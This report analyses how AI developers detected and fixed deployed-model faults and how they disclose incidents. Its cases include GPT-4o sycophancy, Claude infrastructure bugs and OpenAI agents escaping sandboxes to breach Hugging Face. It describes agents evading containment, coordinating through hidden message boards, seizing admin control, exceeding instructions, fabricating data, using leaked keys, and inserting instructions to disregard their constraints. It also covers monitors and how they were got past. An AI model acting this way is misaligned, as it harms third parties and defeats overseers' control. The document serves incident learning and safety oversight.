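OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of ChatGPT supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they edited the model's instructions as a stopgap, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to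 OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The testers' doubts were vague, which made them harder to act on than the complaints. But OpenAI could have extended the trial by a week and asked the testers to find examples of what bothered them, instead of either launching the update or cancelling it. The delay would probably have done little harm, since OpenAI considered the update too minor to announce.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when metrics look good and the only evidence is staff's impressions. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some updates early and announce even subtle changes. Letting staff's doubts outweigh good metrics comes close to double-loop learning, because OpenAI had assumed the opposite when it launched the update. But OpenAI did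 not say how strong a doubt must be to stop a launch.

Later events give mixed evidence on whether the new rules worked. In November 2025, users complained that a newer model, GPT-5.1, was oddly overfamiliar. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The delay shows that OpenAI will stop a launch, but not that the rules it wrote in 2025 were the reason.

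### Three faults in Claude at once

Anthropic's engineers had a harder problem in August 2025, when three unrelated faults made its Claude models worse at overlapping times. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains them:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for a coming version that could handle much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and two days later the share peaked at 16%.
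- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into computer code.
- Also in late August, engineers rewrote the code that picks each next word. This exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for a chip, and the most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration.

The compiler bug had been there for some time, hidden by a workaround that engineers had added in December 2024 for a related problem. They removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the cause of that problem.

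Users noticed that Claude had got worse before Anthropic's tests showed it. By late August developers were sharing examples of bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some suspected Anthropic of deliberately limiting its models, which the company denies. The decline was real even if they were wrong about the cause, so a company shouldn't dismiss a complaint just because the user's explanation is implausible.

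The tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its final answer can still score well. User reports were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the traffic change, but staff did not immediately connect the two. Anthropic had no clear way to match online complaints with recent changes to its systems.

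Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. Users who reported a bad answer therefore gave engineers evidence they might not otherwise have seen. In *Model output quality* (2025), published on its public status page, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the bugs.

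Engineers corrected the faulty setting after eight days. They corrected the routing after 30 days, though the fix took another two weeks to reach every platform. On 9 September Anthropic said it had resolved the compiler bug for two models, but three days later it found that a third, Opus 3, was also affected. It also rolled back the code change for Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the fault there. This was sensible because restoring the old code risked much less than leaving a possible fault in place.

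Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, run continuously on the systems that serve customers, and better tools for investigating complaints. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the commenter Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which check one small piece of code automatically. Hearn objected that Anthropic was mostly promising more tests of the model's answers. The criticism is fair for the compiler bug, since Claude could recover from the mistake in a full answer but not in a test of the word-picking code alone.

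### Claude Code gets worse again

Seven months later, Anthropic published a similar account about Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again blames three separate changes:

| Change | Released | Fixed or reversed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude spent less effort on reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 days |
| A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
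| A new instruction told Claude to keep its answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Anthropic took longest to fix the fault that needed the least investigation. It had deliberately lowered a default setting to make Claude faster, and had told users about the change. When users complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, Anthropic first made the setting easier to see and change. This fix was weak because it relied on each user to change the setting, and most didn't. Anthropic eventually restored the old default.

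Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the second fault. Two unrelated experiments, one of which ran only inside Anthropic, made it difficult for staff to reproduce. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact version that customers get.

Engineers had tested the instruction about short answers for several weeks and found no problem. When they later removed instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's instructions. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make Claude less capable.

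The 2025 promises failed only in part. The promised improvements did not stop users from finding problems that Anthropic's own tests had missed. But the earlier faults were in the systems that run the models, while the later ones were in the product built on top, and Anthropic says it could immediately rule out the underlying systems as the cause this time. The earlier work may have helped with that, although Anthropic doesn't say so.

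Fortune (2026) reports that by then several customers had cancelled their subscriptions and some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier replies. A senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Anthropic said users' reports had allowed it to find the faults, and it reset every subscriber's usage limits. One customer welcomed the explanation but did not believe that everything was fixed.

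### OpenAI takes an internal model out of use

Most of these complaints came from customers, but in the spring or early summer of 2026 the users were OpenAI's own staff. They had limited access to an unreleased model that could work alone on a task for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, says the model took actions that its users had not wanted and existing tests had not revealed. In one case, the model published results on a public website after being told to post them only internally.

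OpenAI paused access. It turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. It also built a monitor that tracks the whole session instead of checking each action separately, and can pause the work and alert the user. It gave users better tools for seeing what the model had done.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI staff recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards and was adjusting them to interrupt people less often.

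Hospitals seldom make this sort of check. OpenAI did, but it published no numbers, and it admits that the model does not misbehave every time staff recreate a situation. The severity ratings are also somewhat questionable. One "low-severity" action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop, and it did nothing only because it timed out. Rating it by the harm it did is the same mistake hospitals make with near misses.

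The AI blogger Zvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and being candid about it, but argued that the repair mostly catches bad actions without removing the tendency behind them. He thought forgotten instructions were unlikely to be the main cause, because the model sometimes stated openly that it was working around a restriction. If he is right, a more capable version may find ways past the monitor. OpenAI would presumably reply that it also changed the training, and that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Without the figures, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the monitor.

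An OpenAI employee quoted by Zvi called the model "well loved" and said that taking it down had slowed the company's own work. OpenAI gives no dates for the first failure, the pause or the return to use, so outsiders can't tell how long staff kept using the model after they first saw the problem.

### Goblins and satellite pictures

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins, a minor fault that was the company's slowest to repair. When users complained in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked the model for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include the word "goblin" in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, but this did not seem alarming, and OpenAI took no action.

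In March 2026, GPT-5.4 produced many more mentions of goblins. Staff found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. In training, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about creatures, and the habit had spread to answers outside that personality. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data. It had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, and that model had the same habit, so it had to add an instruction to its programming tool, Codex, as a stopgap.

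The goblins did no harm in four months, and OpenAI had good reason to give them low priority. If the fault had been more dangerous, the same delay would have let it into another generation of models. The investigation also gave OpenAI's researchers new tools for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training.

In July 2026, Google withdrew an AI image generator from Google Earth a day after adding it. The feature was meant to let people create imaginary landscapes from real places. *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that researchers and specialists who investigate events using public satellite images had complained that people could use it to make convincing fakes. In a statement reproduced in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* (Schenck, 2026), Google blamed users for sharing pictures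 that appeared to break its policies. It planned to bring the feature back with stricter safeguards.

The critics had a stronger point than Google conceded in its explanation. Google acknowledged that people trust Google Earth to show what is really there, and it could have foreseen before launch that some users would pass off invented pictures as real. Stricter safeguards for this feature wouldn't necessarily lead Google to consider such misuse before launching the next one.

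### What the quick repairs had in common

The companies rarely say which teams were involved or what a repair cost, so several entries in this table are judgements based on their accounts:

| Case | Public complaints? | Cheap to act on? | Costly to ignore? | Could one team fix it? | Time from release to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Earth images | Yes | Yes | Yes, for Google's reputation | Probably | 1 day |
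| Flattering GPT-4o | Yes, but not the testers' doubts | Yes | Yes, after launch | Probably | 3 days to a stopgap, about 5 to a full rollback |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Yes | Yes, once staff knew the cause | Yes | Not for the reasoning bug | 4 to 34 days |
| Claude, 2025 | Yes | Yes, once staff knew the cause | Yes | Probably not | 8 to 30 days for the first fixes |
| Goblins | Yes | No, it required changes to training | No | Probably not | About 4 months from the first clear sign |
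| OpenAI's internal model | Mostly not | No, staff lost a useful tool | Unclear | Unclear | Not published |

Five of the six cases drew public complaints, so complaints alone do not explain why some were resolved faster. In the two fastest cases, the company had just made one conspicuous change and could undo it. Diagnosis took longer when several changes overlapped or when the fault involved more than one product. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning involved the reasoning feature, Claude Code, and the interface between Claude Code and the model, and engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Companies could probably diagnose faults much faster by releasing fewer changes at once and listing them beside a chart of complaints.

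Commercial pressure does not always lead companies to fix faulty AI systems. Before the GPT-4o launch, it favoured the faulty model because users in the trial liked it. After the launch, public embarrassment pushed OpenAI to change it. A fault that users enjoy or never notice may create no such pressure, so an AI system that gives worse advice to some groups without their noticing could stay in use for a long time.

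An obvious fault and a loud public reaction are not always enough to produce a working fix either. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. Journalists who asked about it at first got only the reply "legacy media lies", according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it’s illegal*. After a global backlash, Musk's social network X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating such images where they are illegal, as DW reports. The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing restriction was not yet working. Announced fixes therefore need checking, as do hospitals' declarations that they have followed safety alerts.

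OpenAI's internal pause is the most encouraging case, because the company gave up something useful without customers demanding it. But acting was also easier because the people who saw the failures worked for the organisation that could stop the model, so they didn't have to persuade another company. The case is weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards in general, given that the Hugging Face breach became public the same month.

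### The cases companies leave out

These cases show that reports can change a deployed AI system within days. They don't show how often this happens, because companies choose what to publish. A company that fixed one reported problem and ignored 99 others could publish an equally impressive account of the one it fixed. Anthropic, in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025) in *Anthropic*, says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail and did so because of the scope and complexity of the faults.

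The companies also wrote the explanations themselves, usually after the repair. Anthropic had little reason to invent its admission that customers found faults its own tests had missed, since the admission makes the company look careless. OpenAI's statement that its new safeguards missed only minor problems is less believable, because it makes OpenAI look good and outsiders cannot check it.

Sometimes the public learns of an incident only because a journalist finds it. In September 2026, after an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May (Schoon, 2026, *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago*). Google may have changed its testing immediately, but for four months nobody outside the company could have counted the incident as a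 success or a failure.

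## How OpenAI handled warnings before and after the Hugging Face breach

Over three days in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied some private data. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs three times in the previous seven weeks. Once they worked out what the agents were doing, and another time they made substantial repairs, but the tests continued. OpenAI has since changed its rules on whom staff must tell about such warnings and when they must stop a model. It has also begun publishing reports of its models' misbehaviour.

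### The sighting in late May

OpenAI ran much of its training and testing in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often had no internet access. Agents in them could still fetch software packages from an internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report on the breach, on 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in that service asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work separately could now exchange messages. By 26 May, some had also used the service to reach the internet.

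Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw some of the forbidden internet access. This counts as an incident rather than a near miss because the agents had broken their intended limits. But the leaders who handled a later incident in July did not know about the board, so the team's observation was either not passed on or passed to the wrong people.

OpenAI had a written procedure in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May for models that the EU's AI Act covers, with steps for triage, investigation and reporting. The trouble may have been that nobody knew how to classify the problem. OpenAI says that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit its categories of safety or security incident. A researcher who finds agents leaving each other notes could reasonably take this for a security problem, a bug in the training setup or just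 a curiosity.

The lost warning mattered partly because the model that later drove the breach was still in training. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of one of the training runs that produced the model. Serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents became more common during the run. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common, and training rewarded some of these attempts. The model may have been learning these habits during the weeks when nobody acted on the warning, much as the goblins got into GPT-5.5 before OpenAI found their cause.

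An investigation in May could also have found one of the conditions behind the July breach. On 8 May an agent had tried to break out while working on a spreadsheet task that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because it depended on files the agent could not open. The July tests had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Staff could not have known which of the 198 were impossible, but they could have given agents an acceptable way to give up.

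### The alert on 27 June

On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit software flaws. They also worked out that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop.

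OpenAI has not explained the advice. A plausible guess is that staff expect agents in a hacking test to set off security alarms, so they thought tracing the alert to the test was enough. But the test gave agents particular programs to attack, and OpenAI's own network was not among them. Tracing the alert to the test did not show that it was harmless. Similarly, nurses at Cedars-Sinai had stopped thinking of interruptions at the drug cabinet as worth reporting.

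It's also unclear who could have stopped the test. The on-call staff gave advice, and OpenAI later promised to settle who may pause or end such work, which suggests that people were unsure in June. Stopping would have delayed some research, but no customer depended on the test. The day before the alert, agents had taken administrator-level control of the package service, and they used it until 4 July. Stopping the test on 27 June could have ended this a week earlier.

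OpenAI had made the opposite choice with the long-running model, withdrawing it from its own staff after seeing unwanted actions. Users could see at once that something was wrong in that case because the model had disregarded their instructions. In the ExploitGym test, nobody was waiting for the agents' work, and attacking a server looked a lot like the assigned task.

### A repair that left the behaviour alone

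Late on 4 July the agents used the package service so heavily that it stopped working. The next day responders found signs that the agents controlled the service, including accounts the agents had created for themselves. Staff took the service offline, kept a copy of its contents and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over two days they blocked the flaw the agents had used, removed a shared password from new jobs, restricted what agents could request and told the software's maker about the flaw. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

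These were good fixes by the standard of the action hierarchy, since none of them relied on a model to behave well. But they addressed the wrong problem, or at least too little of it. Staff closed the route the agents had taken and did nothing about agents that cooperated across separate tests and kept looking for ways out. Rebuilding the service erased the message board only as a side effect.

Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, so anyone checking then might have thought the repair had worked. An attempt succeeded just after midnight on 8 July (UTC), less than two days after the service came back. By that afternoon, agents had a new message board, built by a different method from the first.

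This is close to a textbook case of Argyris's single-loop learning, although ignorance was part of the reason. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July were unaware that the board existed or that the agents' messages were important. Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June, eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May, almost six weeks before the July response.

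An internal tracker might have prevented this if researchers and security staff had both used it, with one entry for the message board and one person responsible for it. The entry would have shown that the problem was still open, and whoever approved the restart would have had to explain why it was safe to go ahead. If researchers made the May sighting, a tracker used only by the security team would not have included it.

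### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents, which had by then turned back to OpenAI's internal network. A day later the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its breach, and that the address of an OpenAI server had appeared in its investigation. OpenAI announced its part in the breach on 21 July.

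OpenAI therefore found out about the breach mainly because its agents kept going. If they had stopped on 13 July, after breaking into Hugging Face, the alert six days later would not have gone off. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack through the server address, but OpenAI would then have learned of it from Hugging Face.

Because OpenAI's staff could only shut down the jobs they knew about, stopping the model completely took longer than deciding to stop it. By 23 July they had reported shutting down everything that used that family of models, but on 29 July they found one more version still running.

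Hugging Face had in effect filed the incident report, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked for several remedies, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. They included $100 million worth of computing resources for building cyber defences, and the release of details that others in the industry could study. Executives at AI companies were also pressing for details. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI published the report on 26 August.

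### How much of this is hindsight?

In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. In a shorter account for the public, published the same day, it wrote that they "should" have done so.

For the first two warnings, "could" seems fair. In May nobody had seen agents from separate tasks work together to attack another company. To judge the advice of 27 June, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. We only remember this alert because of what followed, and if hacking tests set off 50 alerts a month, staff could hardly stop every test each time.

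By 5 July, staff knew that agents had taken over a shared service and created accounts to keep control of it. They should have kept the tests switched off until someone could explain why the agents had done this, and two days was very little time to find out. They did not need to foresee the attack on Hugging Face to make that decision.

Ending one test on 27 June might have done little to prevent the breach, since agents in other runs had also used the board. Leaving the tests off after 5 July probably would have prevented this breach, because agents in those tests carried it out. But OpenAI would still have had a model with the same habits, which might have shown up elsewhere.

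*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, blamed a combination of missing security controls and models that improved faster than the company expected. OpenAI also points to its chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. The monitors covered many training runs and most use of coding agents inside the company but did not run on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitors it had by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

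That estimate is probably right, but the test favoured the monitors, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make them better at catching this kind of behaviour. The result is weak evidence of how well they would catch a new kind. A lack of alerts was also only part of the problem, since staff had an alert on 27 June, understood it, and let the test run.

Many security experts think basic controls could have prevented a lot of such incidents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI treats a deep problem as a mostly routine one. Elsewhere he describes both severe misalignment and a total failure of infrastructure and supervision. The events of early July partly support both views. Better isolation would have kept the agents in, whatever their goals. But the agents got past a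 round of security repairs in under two days, which is a reason to worry about any plan that depends on closing every route out.

Mowshowitz's other complaint, that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning, is more useful for learning from the case. If the on-call staff in June didn't know that the agents had gained administrator control, OpenAI needs to give responders better information. If they knew but thought they had no authority to stop the test, it needs to give them that authority. If they knew and had the authority but judged the risk acceptable, the problem was their judgement, and neither change would help. A hospital's root cause analysis would normally include interviews to find this out. OpenAI says it is still looking at the working practices behind the response.

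### What OpenAI promised in August

OpenAI's plan for handling future warnings answers the failures of the summer fairly directly:

- Staff will have a list of behaviours that they must escalate, graded by severity. Examples include trying to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. Agents had done both by the end of May.
- The plan will name the teams that must take part in the response, including security and safety staff. This is meant to stop one team from knowing something that another needs.
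- It will also settle who may pause or end a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. The last of these would have applied on 7 July.

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most severe alerts page people at any hour. The biggest change is that OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

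In June a test continued unless someone made the case for stopping it, but under the new rule doubt is enough to stop it. The responders on 27 June had confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe. That depends on how OpenAI grades severity, and someone could easily give too low a grade to a scan of an internal network by agents in a hacking test.

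A rule like this also gives busy staff a reason to dismiss alerts quickly as false alarms. When a pause holds up a colleague's experiment, it is tempting to conclude that the test harness probably caused the alert. OpenAI could guard against this by having someone outside the team re-examine a random sample of dismissed alerts.

The plan also changes how OpenAI monitors and trains its models. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, including tests like those in July, which were not covered before. It is rewarding models in training for saying that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also teaching them to distrust instructions from other agents without the authority to issue them. During the breach, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's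 systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

Not all of this existed in August, although the technical report lists much of it under "Changes made". Several of the listed items are tools that OpenAI "is developing", including one for halting tests across the whole company. The report describes the protocol for escalating misalignment in the future tense.

OpenAI also had a reason for the changes besides the breach. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI might have tightened its research systems because of Astra even without the breach. The rules on escalation and restarts are easier to attribute to the breach because they closely match the failures.

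### Another escape, and the position in November

The plan had its first public test within a month, when a different research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in the network filtering. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the mechanism for stopping the model failed. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

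OpenAI responded much faster and more broadly than in June, and the pause suggests that the people in charge now heard about such events and were willing to stop work. The technical measures worked less well. OpenAI had promised in August to restrict outside connections and build better ways of halting runs, but a model found a gap in the restrictions before the new ways of halting runs worked reliably.

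On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. OpenAI now thinks developers should have to produce safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its early guidelines for safety cases include a section on investigating misalignment incidents, so unexplained behaviour would make it harder to start the next run if such documentation were required.

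In November the company described its safeguards again in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, summarises the rules for stopping runs. Set beside the August plan, these are the clearest changes:

| Aim | August | November |
|---|---|---|
| Halt a run quickly | Tool in development | A research job's model output stops within 35 seconds of an order |
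| Halt a run without waiting for staff | In development, for pages that nobody answers | Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet |
| Keep agents off the internet | Staff narrowing or removing access | Frontier training runs with no live internet access |
| Look for gaps before agents find them | Automated testing in development | OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment |

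These are strong fixes by the hospital standard. The automatic stop is the strongest because it works even if the person on call would have advised against stopping. But it covers only one kind of event. Agents that exchanged notes inside OpenAI's network without reaching the internet, as they did on 12 May, would not trigger it, so a monitor or a person would have to notice them.

OpenAI's own 35-second figure covers only the last step, from the order to stop until the stop itself. In the summer, about three weeks passed between the first security alert and a lasting stop, and nearly all of that time went on recognising the problem and deciding what to do. In the September escape, OpenAI was willing to act, but the mechanism didn't work. OpenAI could test how staff respond and whether the mechanism works together, by sending staff a realistic false alert without warning and timing everything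 from the alert to the stop. Outsiders would learn more from the published results of a few such drills than from the 35-second figure.

### The wiki incident

OpenAI's handling of warnings improved faster than its willingness to publish them. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers. People had made about 20 edits there in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

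The next day OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed the episode, which it now calls the "wiki incident". Ten days earlier, it had published a long report about agents communicating where they shouldn't.

Filling an abandoned wiki with notes probably hurt very few people, and a company that ranks incidents by harm would put it near the bottom. But it was valuable evidence for anyone outside OpenAI, because it showed the same tendency to keep shared notes in whatever system was available, this time in public. With this episode, outsiders had found two involving OpenAI's agents before OpenAI told anyone about them.

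OpenAI responded on X that it was "past time" to define when and how it shares misalignment incidents (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). It promised a framework within weeks and published one on 16 September.

### The framework for reporting misalignment

Under the new procedure, any employee may flag a suspected case, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI is to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Cases that need a larger investigation, which are generally complex and involve other organisations, take longer. An employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues disagree.

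Along with the framework OpenAI published its first six reports. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, notes that all of them concern unreleased research models or training runs:

- An unreleased model related to Astra put unauthorised instructions into the summaries it wrote to keep track of long tasks. Some told it to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
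- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to hide mistakes and to invent missing data without saying so.
- A model looking for company earnings searched public code for leaked access keys and used one. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up.
- Models uploaded data and an image to public file-sharing sites, without asking the user, so that they could cite the data or search for the image.
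- Models used the internal package service to pass requests and answers between separate training runs.
- Agents working together put a workbook on public sites so that other agents could fetch it, although their instructions were to use only local files.

None of these incidents did anything like the damage of the Hugging Face breach, and it is a good sign about the framework that OpenAI reported them. If developers published only their worst incidents, others would have few chances to learn from near misses. OpenAI also says it will lean towards disclosure when it isn't sure how much an incident matters. Other developers can immediately check their own models for the same behaviour, and any company with agents and a file server might want to check for the habit described in the last three reports.

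The deadlines are less impressive than they look, because the firmest ones apply to the incidents that matter least. The slowest track has no deadline as firm as those on the other two. It covers complex cases involving third parties, so another breach like Hugging Face's would probably fall under it. OpenAI may issue an early notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can hold back the details. There are good reasons for this. For example, publishing an unpatched flaw in someone else's software would help attackers.

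A deadline also can't start until somebody notices the problem. According to Fried and Sabin, the uploads to file-sharing sites happened in October and January. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six reports as covering behaviour the company observed in the previous six months. If both are right, more than four months passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the October upload.

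OpenAI's own staff decide what qualifies. The company says it wants more objective criteria and hopes to develop them with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Chen told Axios that no industry-wide framework with explicit disclosure standards exists, so OpenAI is acting voluntarily. That is to its credit, but the wiki incident stayed private when the company had this same discretion. Employees who disagree with the review team can appeal to OpenAI's leaders, who have more reason than anyone to worry about bad publicity. American pilots refused to report to the FAA because it could punish them. OpenAI's employees face a milder version of this problem because the people who read their reports also run the company those reports might embarrass.

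Outsiders could use the method Sari and colleagues applied to hospital reports to measure how much the framework misses. An independent group would read a random sample of agents' transcripts, list the cases that meet OpenAI's definition, and count how many had appeared on the public page. Without access to transcripts, outsiders could track how often journalists and researchers find an incident before OpenAI publishes it, though this is a rougher indicator.

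The framework also sets deadlines for publication, but a company could meet all of them and still leave the same fault in the next model. One of the six reports describes the message board that an internal team saw in the package service in May.

### Did other developers look for the same thing?

An account as detailed as OpenAI's should help competitors check their own systems, much as one company's discovery of the defective orange wire led others to inspect the same part. Competitors could search old logs for agents that leave notes for one another, see whether their monitors cover internal tests, and find out who is allowed to stop a run at night.

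Mowshowitz's posts on the breach also cover similar but less severe incidents elsewhere. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed that its agents, too, got out of test environments and hacked other systems. A company might make such a disclosure because OpenAI's announcement led it to search its logs, or because it already knew about the problem and felt safer admitting it after OpenAI had. The published statement would be much the same in either case. Both would be good results, but only in the first case would OpenAI's disclosure have uncovered a hidden fault.

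Good evidence that OpenAI's disclosure led to a fix at Anthropic or Meta would show that the company began searching for incidents after 21 July, found one, and changed a safeguard because of it. Some doubt would still remain, because METR's May report on misbehaving agents had already given the companies a reason to search.

Google did not confirm the May break-ins by its Gemini model until September, although OpenAI had gone public in July. OpenAI's example may have led Google to improve its tests, but for those two months Google still told no one outside the company what had happened, so other developers could not learn from its incident.

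## Laws that require incident reports, and powers to require a fix

OpenAI decides which incidents to include in its new public reports. Laws in the European Union and three American states limit some of that choice, but they mostly require a report only after serious harm, and the AI breaches of 2026 did little harm of the kinds the laws list. Regulators of cars and medical devices receive far more reports and can force a company to repair its product, although many of those reports leave out information an engineer would need.

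| Regime | Who must report | Main trigger | Deadline | Can a regulator require a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI systems | Provider | Death, serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days | Yes, including withdrawal |
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Provider | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay", with fixed limits in a voluntary code | Yes, including recall |
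| California's SB 53 | Developer | Death or injury, or dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No, only fines |
| US automated vehicles | Maker or operator | Crashes that meet listed conditions | 5 days for serious crashes | Yes, including recall |
| US medical devices | Mainly the manufacturer | Death, serious injury or a malfunction that could cause them | Usually 30 days | Yes, including recall |

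### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or controlling part of a medical device. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must report any serious incident to the authority that enforces product safety in the country where it happened. An incident is serious if the AI system directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (definition quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

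The European Commission's *Article 73* normally gives a provider 15 days to report an incident after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider that doesn't yet know enough for a full report can send an incomplete one first.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, while the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. Under the EU's general product safety rules, these can include withdrawing or recalling the product. During its investigation, the provider must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. An AI developer can meet this rule more easily than a hospital can, by saving a copy of the faulty version.

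On paper, this covers most of the steps from a report to a fix. But Article 73 doesn't require anyone to check months later that the fix worked, or to tell the person who was harmed what changed.

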